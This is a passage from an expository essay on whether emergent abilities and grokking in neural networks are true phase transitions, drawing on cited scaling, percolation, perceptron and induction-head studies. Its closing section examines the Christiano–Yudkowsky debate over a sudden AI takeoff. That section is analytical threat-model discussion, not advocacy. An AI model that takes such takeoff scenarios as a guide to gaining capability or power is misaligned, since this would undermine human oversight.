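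Between 6 and 13 billion parameters, the odds of a correct answer grew about sevenfold for each doubling of size. Between 13 and 175 billion, they grew less than threefold per doubling on average, so the figures do not show that improvement sped up after 13 billion. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion as the size at which three-digit arithmetic emerges, although accuracy there was only 8%. Their threshold is the size of the first model clearly better than chance, which need not be where the score rises most.

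### How the scoring rule can create a steep rise

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sharp jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The average score is then p¹⁰ if only an exact match gets credit, whereas the average number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

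| Probability that a token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the model makes a fifth fewer errors, but it still has about an even chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test at both values of p. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, accuracy rises from 11% to 90%. As in tasks with many steps, this steep rise is a crossover if p changes smoothly with model size.

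Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of errors in the same outputs fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

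Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier count had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a rule that gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and otherwise none. The 92% is the share of claimed cases that appeared under these rules, not the share that stopped looking emergent when scored differently. The researchers could rescore the tests only for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its abilities on multiple-choice tests no longer looked emergent under a continuous score.

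The score on a single multiple-choice question jumps even when the model's probabilities change smoothly, because a tiny change can put the correct option ahead of the others. The average score over a whole test rises gradually if different questions switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, and steeply if they all switch at about the same size.

However, a smooth score is not always a better measure of the ability. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a count of wrong digits treats them alike, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10. They argue that an arbitrary continuous score may not measure progress toward learning a task. An almost correct answer may also be useless to users, in which case the exact-match curve describes the ability better.

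### Thresholds that remain under smooth scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss fell steadily even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it does not predict where accuracy begins to rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. At the same loss, models of different sizes had almost the same scores. Scores improved from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four, which consist of exam questions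 and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores for the two exam datasets. The probability that a model gave the correct option also stayed at chance until the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better), improved earlier. But this improvement did not require any knowledge of the answers, because a model can lower its score just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that always gives 70% to option A and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. In Du and colleagues' data, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

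This is good evidence that scoring rules do not create every threshold, but it does not establish a jump. Du and colleagues describe performance as zero (random guessing) above a loss η and as some function f(L) below it. The curve has a kink at η, as at a continuous transition, if f starts from zero there, and a jump if f starts from a higher value. They report that scores climb gradually below a loss of 2.2, which favours a kink, though a crossover with a slightly rounded corner would look the same in their graphs.

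The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the study's mixture of training text and its way of dividing text into tokens. Because loss determines the score regardless of model size, a smaller model can also pass the threshold if it trains on enough data. A threshold in model size appears only when the amount of data is fixed.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, based on theory. It presents a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve below a minimum number of layers. This shows that some limits on small models do not depend on scoring. But layers come in whole numbers, so every change from one depth to the next is a step. The minimum is also only the depth at which the ability becomes possible, and training may produce it reliably only in much larger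 models.

### Emergence as percolation

Lubana and colleagues propose a stricter definition of emergence with three conditions. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve at the same time, and the model must learn, at that same point, a structure in the data that those tasks share. They compare this structure to the order in a crystal and argue that AI researchers, like physicists, need order parameters that detect such structure directly.

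Researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with its own grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. The control parameter was the amount of training data, in which hardly any sentence appeared twice. Scores on several narrow tasks began to improve suddenly around the points where the model had learned the grammar and the rules about word combinations.

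Lubana and colleagues model this as percolation on a network with two kinds of nodes, entities such as "man" and properties such as "tall". We can treat each pair in the training data as a link. Suppose there are n entities and k properties, and the data contain a random fraction p of all possible pairs. Each entity links to about pk properties, and each property to about pn entities. A cluster keeps growing if p²nk is greater than 1, so a giant cluster appears once the data contain about √(nk) different pairs. With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, that is 2,000 of the 4 million possible pairs. Four times as many properties would double the number of pairs needed.

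This kind of percolation is a continuous transition, and a simple calculation shows how gradually it can begin. Suppose n and k are equal, and the model can judge an unseen combination only if both words are in the giant cluster.

| Pairs in the data, relative to the threshold | Words in the giant cluster | Combinations with both words in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
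| 2.0 | 80% | 63% |

In this example, the ability is absent up to an exact point and then grows from zero, with an initial slope of zero. On a graph covering a thousandfold range of data, the same curve would look sudden.

The main evidence for Lubana and colleagues' model is that it predicts how the point of emergence moves when they change the structure of the data. This supports the idea that the trained network is learning connections between words. It is weaker evidence for a particular kind of transition, because a smooth crossover could shift in the same way.

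### Training runs that fall into two groups

Graphs like Wei and colleagues' usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers many times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. For one task, they trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

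At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew, the share of high-accuracy runs increased gradually, and so did the average accuracy over all runs. But the most common accuracy jumped from low to high once most runs were in the high-accuracy group.

A series with one run per size can therefore show a sharp threshold where none exists. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. The graph would then seem to have a clear threshold, but repeating the experiment could move it by several sizes.

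The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so exact matching did not cause the split. They then took a published language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, all runs reached that level at only 10%.

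The groups in this experiment differed mainly in whether their models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Learning the format may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exams. It does not easily explain all of it, because their word problems had the same threshold but were not multiple-choice, and one multiple-choice reading test had no threshold.

Two groups of networks with shifting proportions resemble a finite system near a first-order transition, which is sometimes in one phase and sometimes in the other. The results show that individual networks can differ sharply in what they have learned even when the average changes smoothly, but they do not identify a first-order transition.

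A distribution can also have two peaks at a continuous transition. A magnet cooled repeatedly with no applied field ends up magnetized up about half the time and down the other half. In a finite two-dimensional Ising magnet, the distribution of magnetization has two peaks even at the critical temperature. The peaks get closer as the grid grows, but slowly: making the grid 1,000 times wider reduces the distance between them by only a little more than half. At a first-order transition, the peaks stay apart however large the system becomes, and the range of the control parameter in which both are common shrinks toward zero.

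To apply this test, researchers would need to repeat all the runs with longer and longer sums and find out why runs fail. In equilibrium, the proportions depend on the free energies of the two phases. But a network that starts from random weights may settle into the nearest solution and stay there, even if a better one exists. The share of successful runs would then reflect how easily training reaches each solution.

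The way the two groups first appear is a hint of a first-order transition. The successful group appeared at high accuracy as soon as the networks had three layers or, in the experiment that varied width, two attention heads per layer (units that select information from other positions in the text). This resembles the first-order example, where the ordered minimum first appears at m = 0.71. A single group that widened and split gradually would have resembled a continuous transition, whose minima separate that way. But going from two layers to three, or from one head to two, is a large change, and a gradual split could have happened at intermediate sizes, if those existed.

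Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so an ability can seem to emerge well above the size at which some networks can already learn it.

### Emergence without a jump

The dispute so far concerns how sharply test scores rise. Krakauer and colleagues argue that sharpness does not define emergence: "There is no requirement for discontinuity". In their account, a property is emergent if a simpler description of the system, with fewer variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Physicists call such a simplification coarse-graining. For instance, fluid dynamics uses pressure and other bulk properties to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules.

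They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when scientists speak of emergence. One is rapid or discontinuous change. The others are new organization as a system grows, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task in another. For a language model, this means looking for new variables inside the network that can stand in for many details. A model that passes an addition test may have learned a compact method for carrying digits or a large collection of special cases. We can't tell which from its score alone, whether the score rises smoothly or jumps.

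On this view, neither Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves nor Wei and colleagues' steep ones settle whether emergence occurs. Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They reject it as evidence of emergence because simple regression can do the same. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because it reports that the statistical pattern of a network's weights changes in kind where the test error peaks.

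Lubana and colleagues also require a newly learned structure, but they keep the condition of nonlinear improvement. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is closer to how scientists in other fields use the word "emergence", but it is less useful for predicting whether the next model will suddenly acquire an ability, because it includes both gradual and abrupt changes.

### Attempts to identify the kind of change in 2026

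The dispute was still open in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases. It adds that researchers still cannot tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

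Some of the year's studies claim that a transition occurs as model size increases. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and finds that the larger model's internal representations of legal reasoning have 45% fewer dimensions, with no such change for mathematics. It likens the difference to a physical phase transition. However, a slow and steady trend could produce the same difference between two sizes, and the paper compares only two.

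*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) uses eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their loss follows a single power law very closely, but the preprint reports a transition in how different abilities vary together. Such a change can happen while the loss stays smooth, as the example of two solutions with equal loss showed. However, eight sizes are too few to tell a singular point from a crossover, and the study has no size other than the number of parameters to increase.

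Two studies of grokking train networks on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero when they reach a number p, and treat p as the size of the system. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds that fluctuations grow with p in a way that strongly disfavours a simple smooth crossover, but it cannot determine the order of the transition. At the largest sizes, one statistic turns negative, as it often does at a first-order transition, but runs with different seeds do not fall into two groups. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) rescales the results of 350 runs so that the curves for different p coincide. The five-state Potts model passed this kind of test almost perfectly even though its transition is first-order, so the test alone cannot determine the order of the transition.

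The clearest result concerns the amount of training data. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with a single attention head that was trained to output the previous token at each position in a sequence. Their two order parameters measure how evenly the head attends to all positions and how strongly it attends to the correct one. They also specified a limit of large networks and long sequences in which the transitions become exact.

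The kind of transition depended on the type of attention. Most language models use softmax attention, which converts scores into positive weights that add up to one. With softmax attention, the free energy had two minima, and which one was deeper changed at about 300 training sequences. The head then switched from attending evenly to copying the correct token, and the loss dropped abruptly, in a first-order transition. With linear attention, which leaves out the conversion, the head began to attend evenly at a continuous transition somewhere between 20 and 100 sequences. The copying pattern then grew through a crossover. Trained networks behaved as the theory predicted in both cases.

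Lavie and colleagues conclude that the first-order transition gives no advance signal and that its onset is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". That holds for someone who only watches the network's behaviour. Their theory predicts where the transition occurs from sequence length and the number of different tokens, and experiments over a range of both agreed with the prediction. They propose studying a two-layer network next, to find out whether the added layer changes the kind of transition.

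## Abrupt learning during training and in models solved exactly

Lavie and colleagues could identify the kind of transition their attention head undergoes because they had derived it. Physicists began deriving such transitions for simpler networks in the 1980s. Their standard model is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and training adjusts a "student" of the same design to match those labels.

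The control parameter is α, the number of examples divided by the number of weights. The order parameter is the overlap R, which is 1 if the student's weights match the teacher's and 0 if they are unrelated. The student's error rate on new inputs is arccos(R)/π, which falls from 50% at R = 0 to zero at R = 1.

### Binary weights and continuous weights

Suppose that every weight is either +1 or −1. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, works through the case of very noisy training, where the mathematics is short. The only control parameter left is x, which is α divided by the strength of the noise. In suitable units, the free energy per weight is

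F(R) = x · arccos(R)/π − s(R).

The first term penalizes errors. The second contains the entropy s(R), which measures how many students have overlap R with the teacher.

A perfect match is always a local minimum of the free energy F, because small departures from it raise F. For example, a student with one wrong weight in 10,000 gives wrong answers to 0.64% of new inputs, which raises the first term of F by about 0.011 at x = 1.69. The entropy rises by only 0.001, because few students are that close to the teacher.

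When examples are scarce, F has another minimum, where the student still performs poorly. Setting the slope of F to zero gives x = π√(1 − R²) · artanh(R) for the states between the extremes. The right-hand side never exceeds 2.08, so this minimum disappears when x is larger than that. The two minima are equally deep at about x = 1.69, where the equilibrium error drops from 30% to zero.

If the weights can take any value and only the overall length of the weight vector is fixed, the entropy s(R) becomes ½ ln(1 − R²) plus a constant. This entropy falls without limit as R approaches 1, so the student can approach the teacher but never match it exactly. Minimizing F gives an error of arctan(π/x)/π, which is smooth for every positive x.

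| x | Error in equilibrium, binary weights | Error in the poor state, binary weights | Error, continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| 1.7 | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 0% | none | 29% |

The two students learn the same task from the same kind of examples and perform almost equally well up to x = 1.5. An observer could not tell from those early errors that one of them is about to jump.

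Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the jump to perfect generalization in training without noise comes at α = 1.245. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) puts it at about 1.249. The paper also finds that a perceptron's error declines smoothly when some of its weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve.

A counting argument gives a rough estimate of the threshold. About e^(0.430N) students have 15% of their weights wrong. Each gets 26% of inputs wrong, so every new example eliminates about 26% of those that remain. After αN examples, the expected number remaining is about e^((0.430 − 0.297α)N), which approaches zero as N grows if α exceeds 1.448. Lyuu and Rivin proved this bound in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, improving on the value of 2.0821 in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization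 in Perceptrons*. The threshold for a typical set of examples can be lower, at 1.245, because a few unusual sets leave a great many students and inflate the average.

These thresholds describe what the examples determine, which is different from what a training method can find. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), four known algorithms can solve the binary problem outside a window of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. In the upper part of that window, the examples already determine the teacher, but an algorithm may still fail to find it. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) describes the obstacle as a frozen, disordered metastable state that coexists with perfect generalization.

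Learning can also be abrupt when weights are continuous. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) analyses networks in which many perceptrons vote on the answer. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the error drops discontinuously for both binary and continuous weights.

Kinzel also describes a jump in which a network loses an ability. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and can recover one from a damaged copy. In one example, a network of 400 neurons stores the letter A and 31 random patterns, and cleans up a noisy A within a few steps. A large network can do this for up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 56 patterns for 400 neurons. Beyond that limit, the network's final states have nothing in common with the stored patterns.

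### A design choice that sets the kind of transition

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, compared networks that differ only in the function each hidden unit applies to its input. A sigmoidal unit has an S-shaped response that levels off at both ends. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs unchanged. The student and teacher networks have the same number of hidden units, K.

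With few examples, all the student's hidden units compute much the same function. With more examples they specialize, and each aligns with a different unit of the teacher. The order parameter is R − S, where R is a student unit's overlap with its matching teacher unit and S is its overlap with the other teacher units.

In a network with two sigmoidal units, specialization begins continuously, and R − S grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold. Swapping the two units reverses the sign of R − S but leaves the network's output unchanged, so the free energy can contain only even powers of R − S, as in a magnet without an external field. With three or more units, this symmetry is absent and the transition is first-order.

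For five sigmoidal units, the specialized state first appears at a scaled training-set size of 44.3 and becomes more stable than the unspecialized state at 46.6. The unspecialized state remains metastable until 62.8, where another poor state replaces it. This second state persists however large the training set becomes, so a network can remain in a poor state even with far more data than it needs to specialize.

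ReLU networks specialize continuously for every K that Oostwal and colleagues examined, and also in the limit of infinitely many units. They also have two competing states after the transition, but both perform almost equally well because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). A unit that points in the wrong direction can therefore replace one that points in the right direction if the remaining units together supply the linear part, x, which is not possible with sigmoidal units.

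Oostwal and colleagues checked the theory on simulated networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units. They started runs slightly closer to one state or the other, and both states persisted. The difference in error between the states was much larger for sigmoidal units. The experiment tests directly for coexistence, but at only one network size, so it supports the calculated order of the transition without establishing it independently.

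Performance also improves less at the jump in specialization than the size of that jump suggests. In very wide sigmoidal networks, the unspecialized state's error levels off at about 0.015, compared with 0.333 for random weights. Training therefore removes more than 95% of the initial error even if the network never specializes.

### Grokking and its hidden progress

In all these models, the control parameter is the amount of data or noise. Grokking instead occurs abruptly over the course of training. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Long after the networks had fitted their training examples, their accuracy on unseen problems rose from near chance to nearly perfect.

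In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network adds numbers modulo 113. It converts the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. They then measured how well the network does with only this mechanism and how much worse it does without it. Both measures changed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy rose steeply only later, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

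Steady progress can look sudden. Suppose the mechanism gives the correct sum a score of g and each of the 112 wrong sums a score of 0. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the correct sum a probability of e^g/(e^g + 112). As g grows from 0 to 8 in steps of 2, this probability goes from 1% to 6%, 33%, 78% and 96%. Most of the rise happens between g = 2 and g = 6, but every quantity changes smoothly, so grokking in this example is a crossover.

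Nanda and colleagues' result makes such an explanation plausible for their network, because the mechanism did not appear all at once. The result doesn't rule out a phase transition in some limit of large networks. To find one, researchers need a theory or experiments that specify the limit.

### A first-order theory of grokking

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, supply such a theory for two kinds of network. One learns a formula with a linear and a cubic part, and the other learns modular addition. For the formula, the control parameter is

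u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise in training, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons and σ_a² a measure of the size of the output weights. More data or less noise raises u, and a wider network lowers it.

The order parameter is the overlap between a single neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. Below the threshold, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At the threshold, two other minima, near +1 and −1, become as deep as the one at zero. The transition is first-order because a neuron that switches to one of these minima does not settle at any value in between.

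But the neurons do not all switch together. Each neuron that aligns with the teacher reduces the network's remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where droplets form and the pressure stops rising. As in the kettle, the two phases coexist while their proportions change gradually.

Their figures for addition modulo 401 show the same pattern. The mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Across that range, u grows by roughly 68% and the network's error shrinks by 30%. The error curve bends where the mixed phase begins and ends, but does not jump. A first-order transition in the neurons therefore appears as a continuous change in performance.

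For the cubic formula, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. As they scaled the networks up in the way the theory requires, the change near a noise level of 0.18 became sharper, and the distribution of neuron overlaps moved closer to the predicted one. This is good evidence for a transition, since a crossover would have stopped sharpening. The networks also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas the corresponding theory for infinitely wide networks, which cannot learn new features, predicts that they need about 500,000.

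The theory describes networks that have trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium, so its equations do not include time and it does not predict a jump during training. Rubin and colleagues note that networks often respond similarly to more training and to more data. This is natural when every training step uses fresh examples, because the amount of data then grows with training time. But in grokking, the network trains repeatedly on the same examples, so n stays fixed while test accuracy rises.

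The calculation also leaves out the delay that defines grokking. Its main approximation replaces the individual training examples with an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance. For modular addition, they use the complete addition table, so no sums are unseen. They report that the changes in the neurons also occur with limited data, where a gap between training and test error can appear.

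If a first-order transition causes the delay, the memorizing solution should behave like a metastable phase, and a network should grok only after a rare fluctuation lets it escape. If the chance of escape is constant at each step, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its average. About 10% of runs would grok within a tenth of the average time, and about 14% would take more than twice the average. If grokking instead comes from steady hidden progress, runs with different seeds should grok at more similar times, so many repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations.

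Researchers can also test for hysteresis by changing the amount of data in both directions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that the generalizing solution is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. They described "ungrokking", in which a network that has already grokked loses its test accuracy when it trains further on a smaller dataset. Researchers can compare the dataset size at which a trained network loses the ability with the size at which a new network gains it. If the first is clearly smaller, and stays so when training lasts ten times longer, both solutions are stable at sizes between the two. If the gap closes with longer training, slow learning caused it.

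The two 2026 studies that vary the modulus tested dependence on size instead, and left the order of the transition open.

### Induction heads

Language models also change abruptly during training. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Curie" followed "Pierre" earlier in a text, the head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Pierre". It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each position.

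Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in the 2022 Transformer Circuits Thread article that reported a bump in the loss. According to Kendiukhov's summary of their figures, all models with more than one layer began to benefit more from earlier text between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The benefit rose from less than 0.15 nats, a unit of loss, to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability as it would without that help.

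If one model's phase change fills the whole range, it takes as much data as all the training before it, so it is less sudden than the term suggests. The curve looks abrupt because little happens beforehand. The need for two heads is enough to produce this shape. Suppose the heads have strengths a and b, the ability to copy is ab, and training reduces the loss (1 − ab)²/2 by gradient descent. Then a grows at the rate b(1 − ab), and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Each head's growth depends on the other's strength, so if both start weak, both improve very slowly at first.

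| Starting strength of each head | Time to 10% of full ability | Time to 90% | Length of the steep part, relative to the halfway time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 24% |

The steep part takes 2.2 units of time in both cases, and the curve is smooth throughout. Starting with weaker heads only lengthens the wait before the rise. If we divide time by the time taken to reach the halfway point, the rise approaches a true step as the starting strength approaches zero, but very slowly. Reducing the starting strength from a thousandth to a millionth only halves the rise's relative length, from 32% to 16%.

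This model is far simpler than a transformer, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could train the same network from progressively smaller initial weights and record how long the rise takes to begin and how long it lasts. If smaller weights lengthen only the wait, the abruptness comes from slow growth from small initial values, and no barrier between two phases is needed to explain it.

Kendiukhov's review uses a similar term, "phase shift", for an even milder change. When a model learns new facts, the circuits that store them first reorganize quickly and then improve slowly within a stable structure. The phase shift is the point between these stages. Improvement also slows on any smooth curve that levels off, so the label doesn't identify the kind of transition.

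### What singular learning theory means by a transition

Some research on how abilities form during training uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. In this theory, a phase is a region of the network's possible parameters. A transition occurs when a change in the number of examples, or in some other quantity, shifts most of the probability to a different region. The switch from pentagons to hexagons described by Chen and colleagues is an example.

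The definition allows transitions of any order. If the two regions are separate, the most probable parameters jump when one region overtakes the other, which corresponds to a first-order transition. If the new region branches off from the old one, as the two minima of a magnet do, the parameters can change continuously, so a transition in this sense does not imply a jump.

Even between separate regions, the switch takes place over a range of sample sizes, and the width of that range follows from Chen and colleagues' free-energy formula, nL + λ ln n. If two solutions differ in complexity λ by Δλ and switch places at n* examples, their free-energy difference changes by about Δλ(ln n* − 1) for each unit of ln n. For the pentagon and hexagon, Δλ is 1.5, and the number of examples nearly doubled as the odds went from 10 to 1 for one solution to 10 to 1 for the other. With the same Δλ and a switch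 at a billion examples, the same reversal of the odds would still require about 17% more examples.

The switch is much sharper if the solutions differ greatly in complexity. With Δλ = 1,500 instead of 1.5, the range at a billion examples shrinks to less than 0.02%. Reorganizing a large part of a network can therefore be close to an exact jump in the Bayesian sense, while acquiring one small feature remains gradual.

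A training run also need not follow changes in Bayesian probability. Chen and colleagues use the term "dynamical transition" only for a run's move from near one solution to near another. The run can lag behind the Bayesian switch or visit solutions that were never the most probable. A change in the training curve is therefore evidence about the run, and linking it to a change in the dominant region requires a separate calculation.

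### A claim of synchronized discontinuities

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, reports a transition in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare's works. They ran five seeds for up to 600 epochs, sampled text from the model during training, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the original text.

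The training and validation losses fell smoothly, but several measures of the generated text changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose in an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. The study calls these changes synchronized discontinuities and argues that they cannot be an artefact of scoring, because independent measures agree.

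Two of the measures are less independent than they seem. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, and they interpret a ratio below 1 as hidden order. But each window contains exactly 21 words, so even if each word is correct independently with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones.

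If p rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This is the main pattern that Hong and Hong report as a "dispersion flip", and a growing share of correct words is enough to produce it. Their other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Poisson distribution, also grows with p for correct words and shrinks for incorrect ones. Much of the agreement between the measures may therefore reflect only the change in p.

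The formula does not explain why, near epoch 240, the ratio for correct words briefly returns towards 1 while the divergence peaks. One possible cause is that the network alternates between good and bad stretches of text, which would make counts vary more from window to window. If so, individual windows would be worth examining, because a distribution with two peaks would be the closest thing in these data to coexisting phases.

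Hong and Hong interpret the temporary rise in errors as a sign that the network is crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition. A simpler explanation is that the network has begun to produce longer strings. There are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones, so a network that produces longer strings can make many more different mistakes before it learns which strings are right.

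To support their interpretation, they cite Rubin and colleagues' theory and list training time among the quantities that can drive the transition it describes. The theory covers changes in data, noise and width at equilibrium, so it does not predict what should happen at epoch 240.

Hong and Hong leave tests for hysteresis, dependence on size and the order of the transition to future work. Their curves average five seeds, which can blur a jump if each run changes at a different epoch. Plotting the runs separately and saving the model more often would show how long the change takes in a single run. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether that time shrinks relative to the epoch at which the change occurs. To test for hysteresis, they would need a quantity they can both raise and lower, such as the proportion of scrambled words in the training text, because training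 time only increases.

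## The argument from phase transitions to a sudden takeoff

A phase transition inside one network is a long way from a takeoff, which is a change in AI progress as a whole. But the term appears in debates about takeoff too, and it can make a sudden one seem more likely. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. AI progress will pass through a phase transition.
2. Phase transitions are discontinuous.
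3. A discontinuity of this kind is a sudden gain in capability.

Few writers state all three, and most who use the term only hint at the conclusion. If "discontinuous" means a jump in the order parameter, only first-order transitions are discontinuous. To keep the argument valid, its defenders must claim that AI progress will pass through a first-order transition, which is much harder to support than the claim that progress will change in character at some point.

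Even a first-order transition gives a sudden takeoff only if the order parameter is closely tied to what AI systems can do in the world and the control parameter crosses the threshold quickly. Physicists class boiling as a first-order transition even though a kettle takes 19 minutes to boil dry, because the classification depends on temperature, not time.

### The debate of 2021

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, and the two debated the question in 2021. Alexander (2022) summarizes both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano thinks that people can nearly always build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier, so AI that transforms the world will follow AI that has already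 changed it a good deal. Yudkowsky thinks that a few discoveries may separate weak systems from overwhelmingly strong ones.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the step to humans led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Alexander calls this step a "near-instant phase transition". He also notes that it took about seven million years and had intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but no mathematics. If we match the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year. That would be a fast takeoff, but the example does not identify a jump, or even an exact transition point.

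Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve that skill. But AI companies, he argued, work directly on making their systems useful and are unlikely to miss such easy gains. Yudkowsky answered that the human brain evolved for tasks like chipping flint and outwitting rivals, yet turned out to be general enough for people to build nuclear plants. In his view, this shows that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once.

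Other summaries of the debate say that Christiano expects continuity and Yudkowsky expects a phase transition. One reader of the transcript objected to this kind of opposition because continuous models can have phase changes, and gave boiling water and a simple equation for self-improving AI as examples. Christiano replied that he usually thinks about more sophisticated models with the same kind of phase transition, so the term did not distinguish his position from Yudkowsky's. The term also covered two quite different examples, since only boiling has a jump.

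### A growth equation with no turning point

The equation is

da/dt = h + ra,

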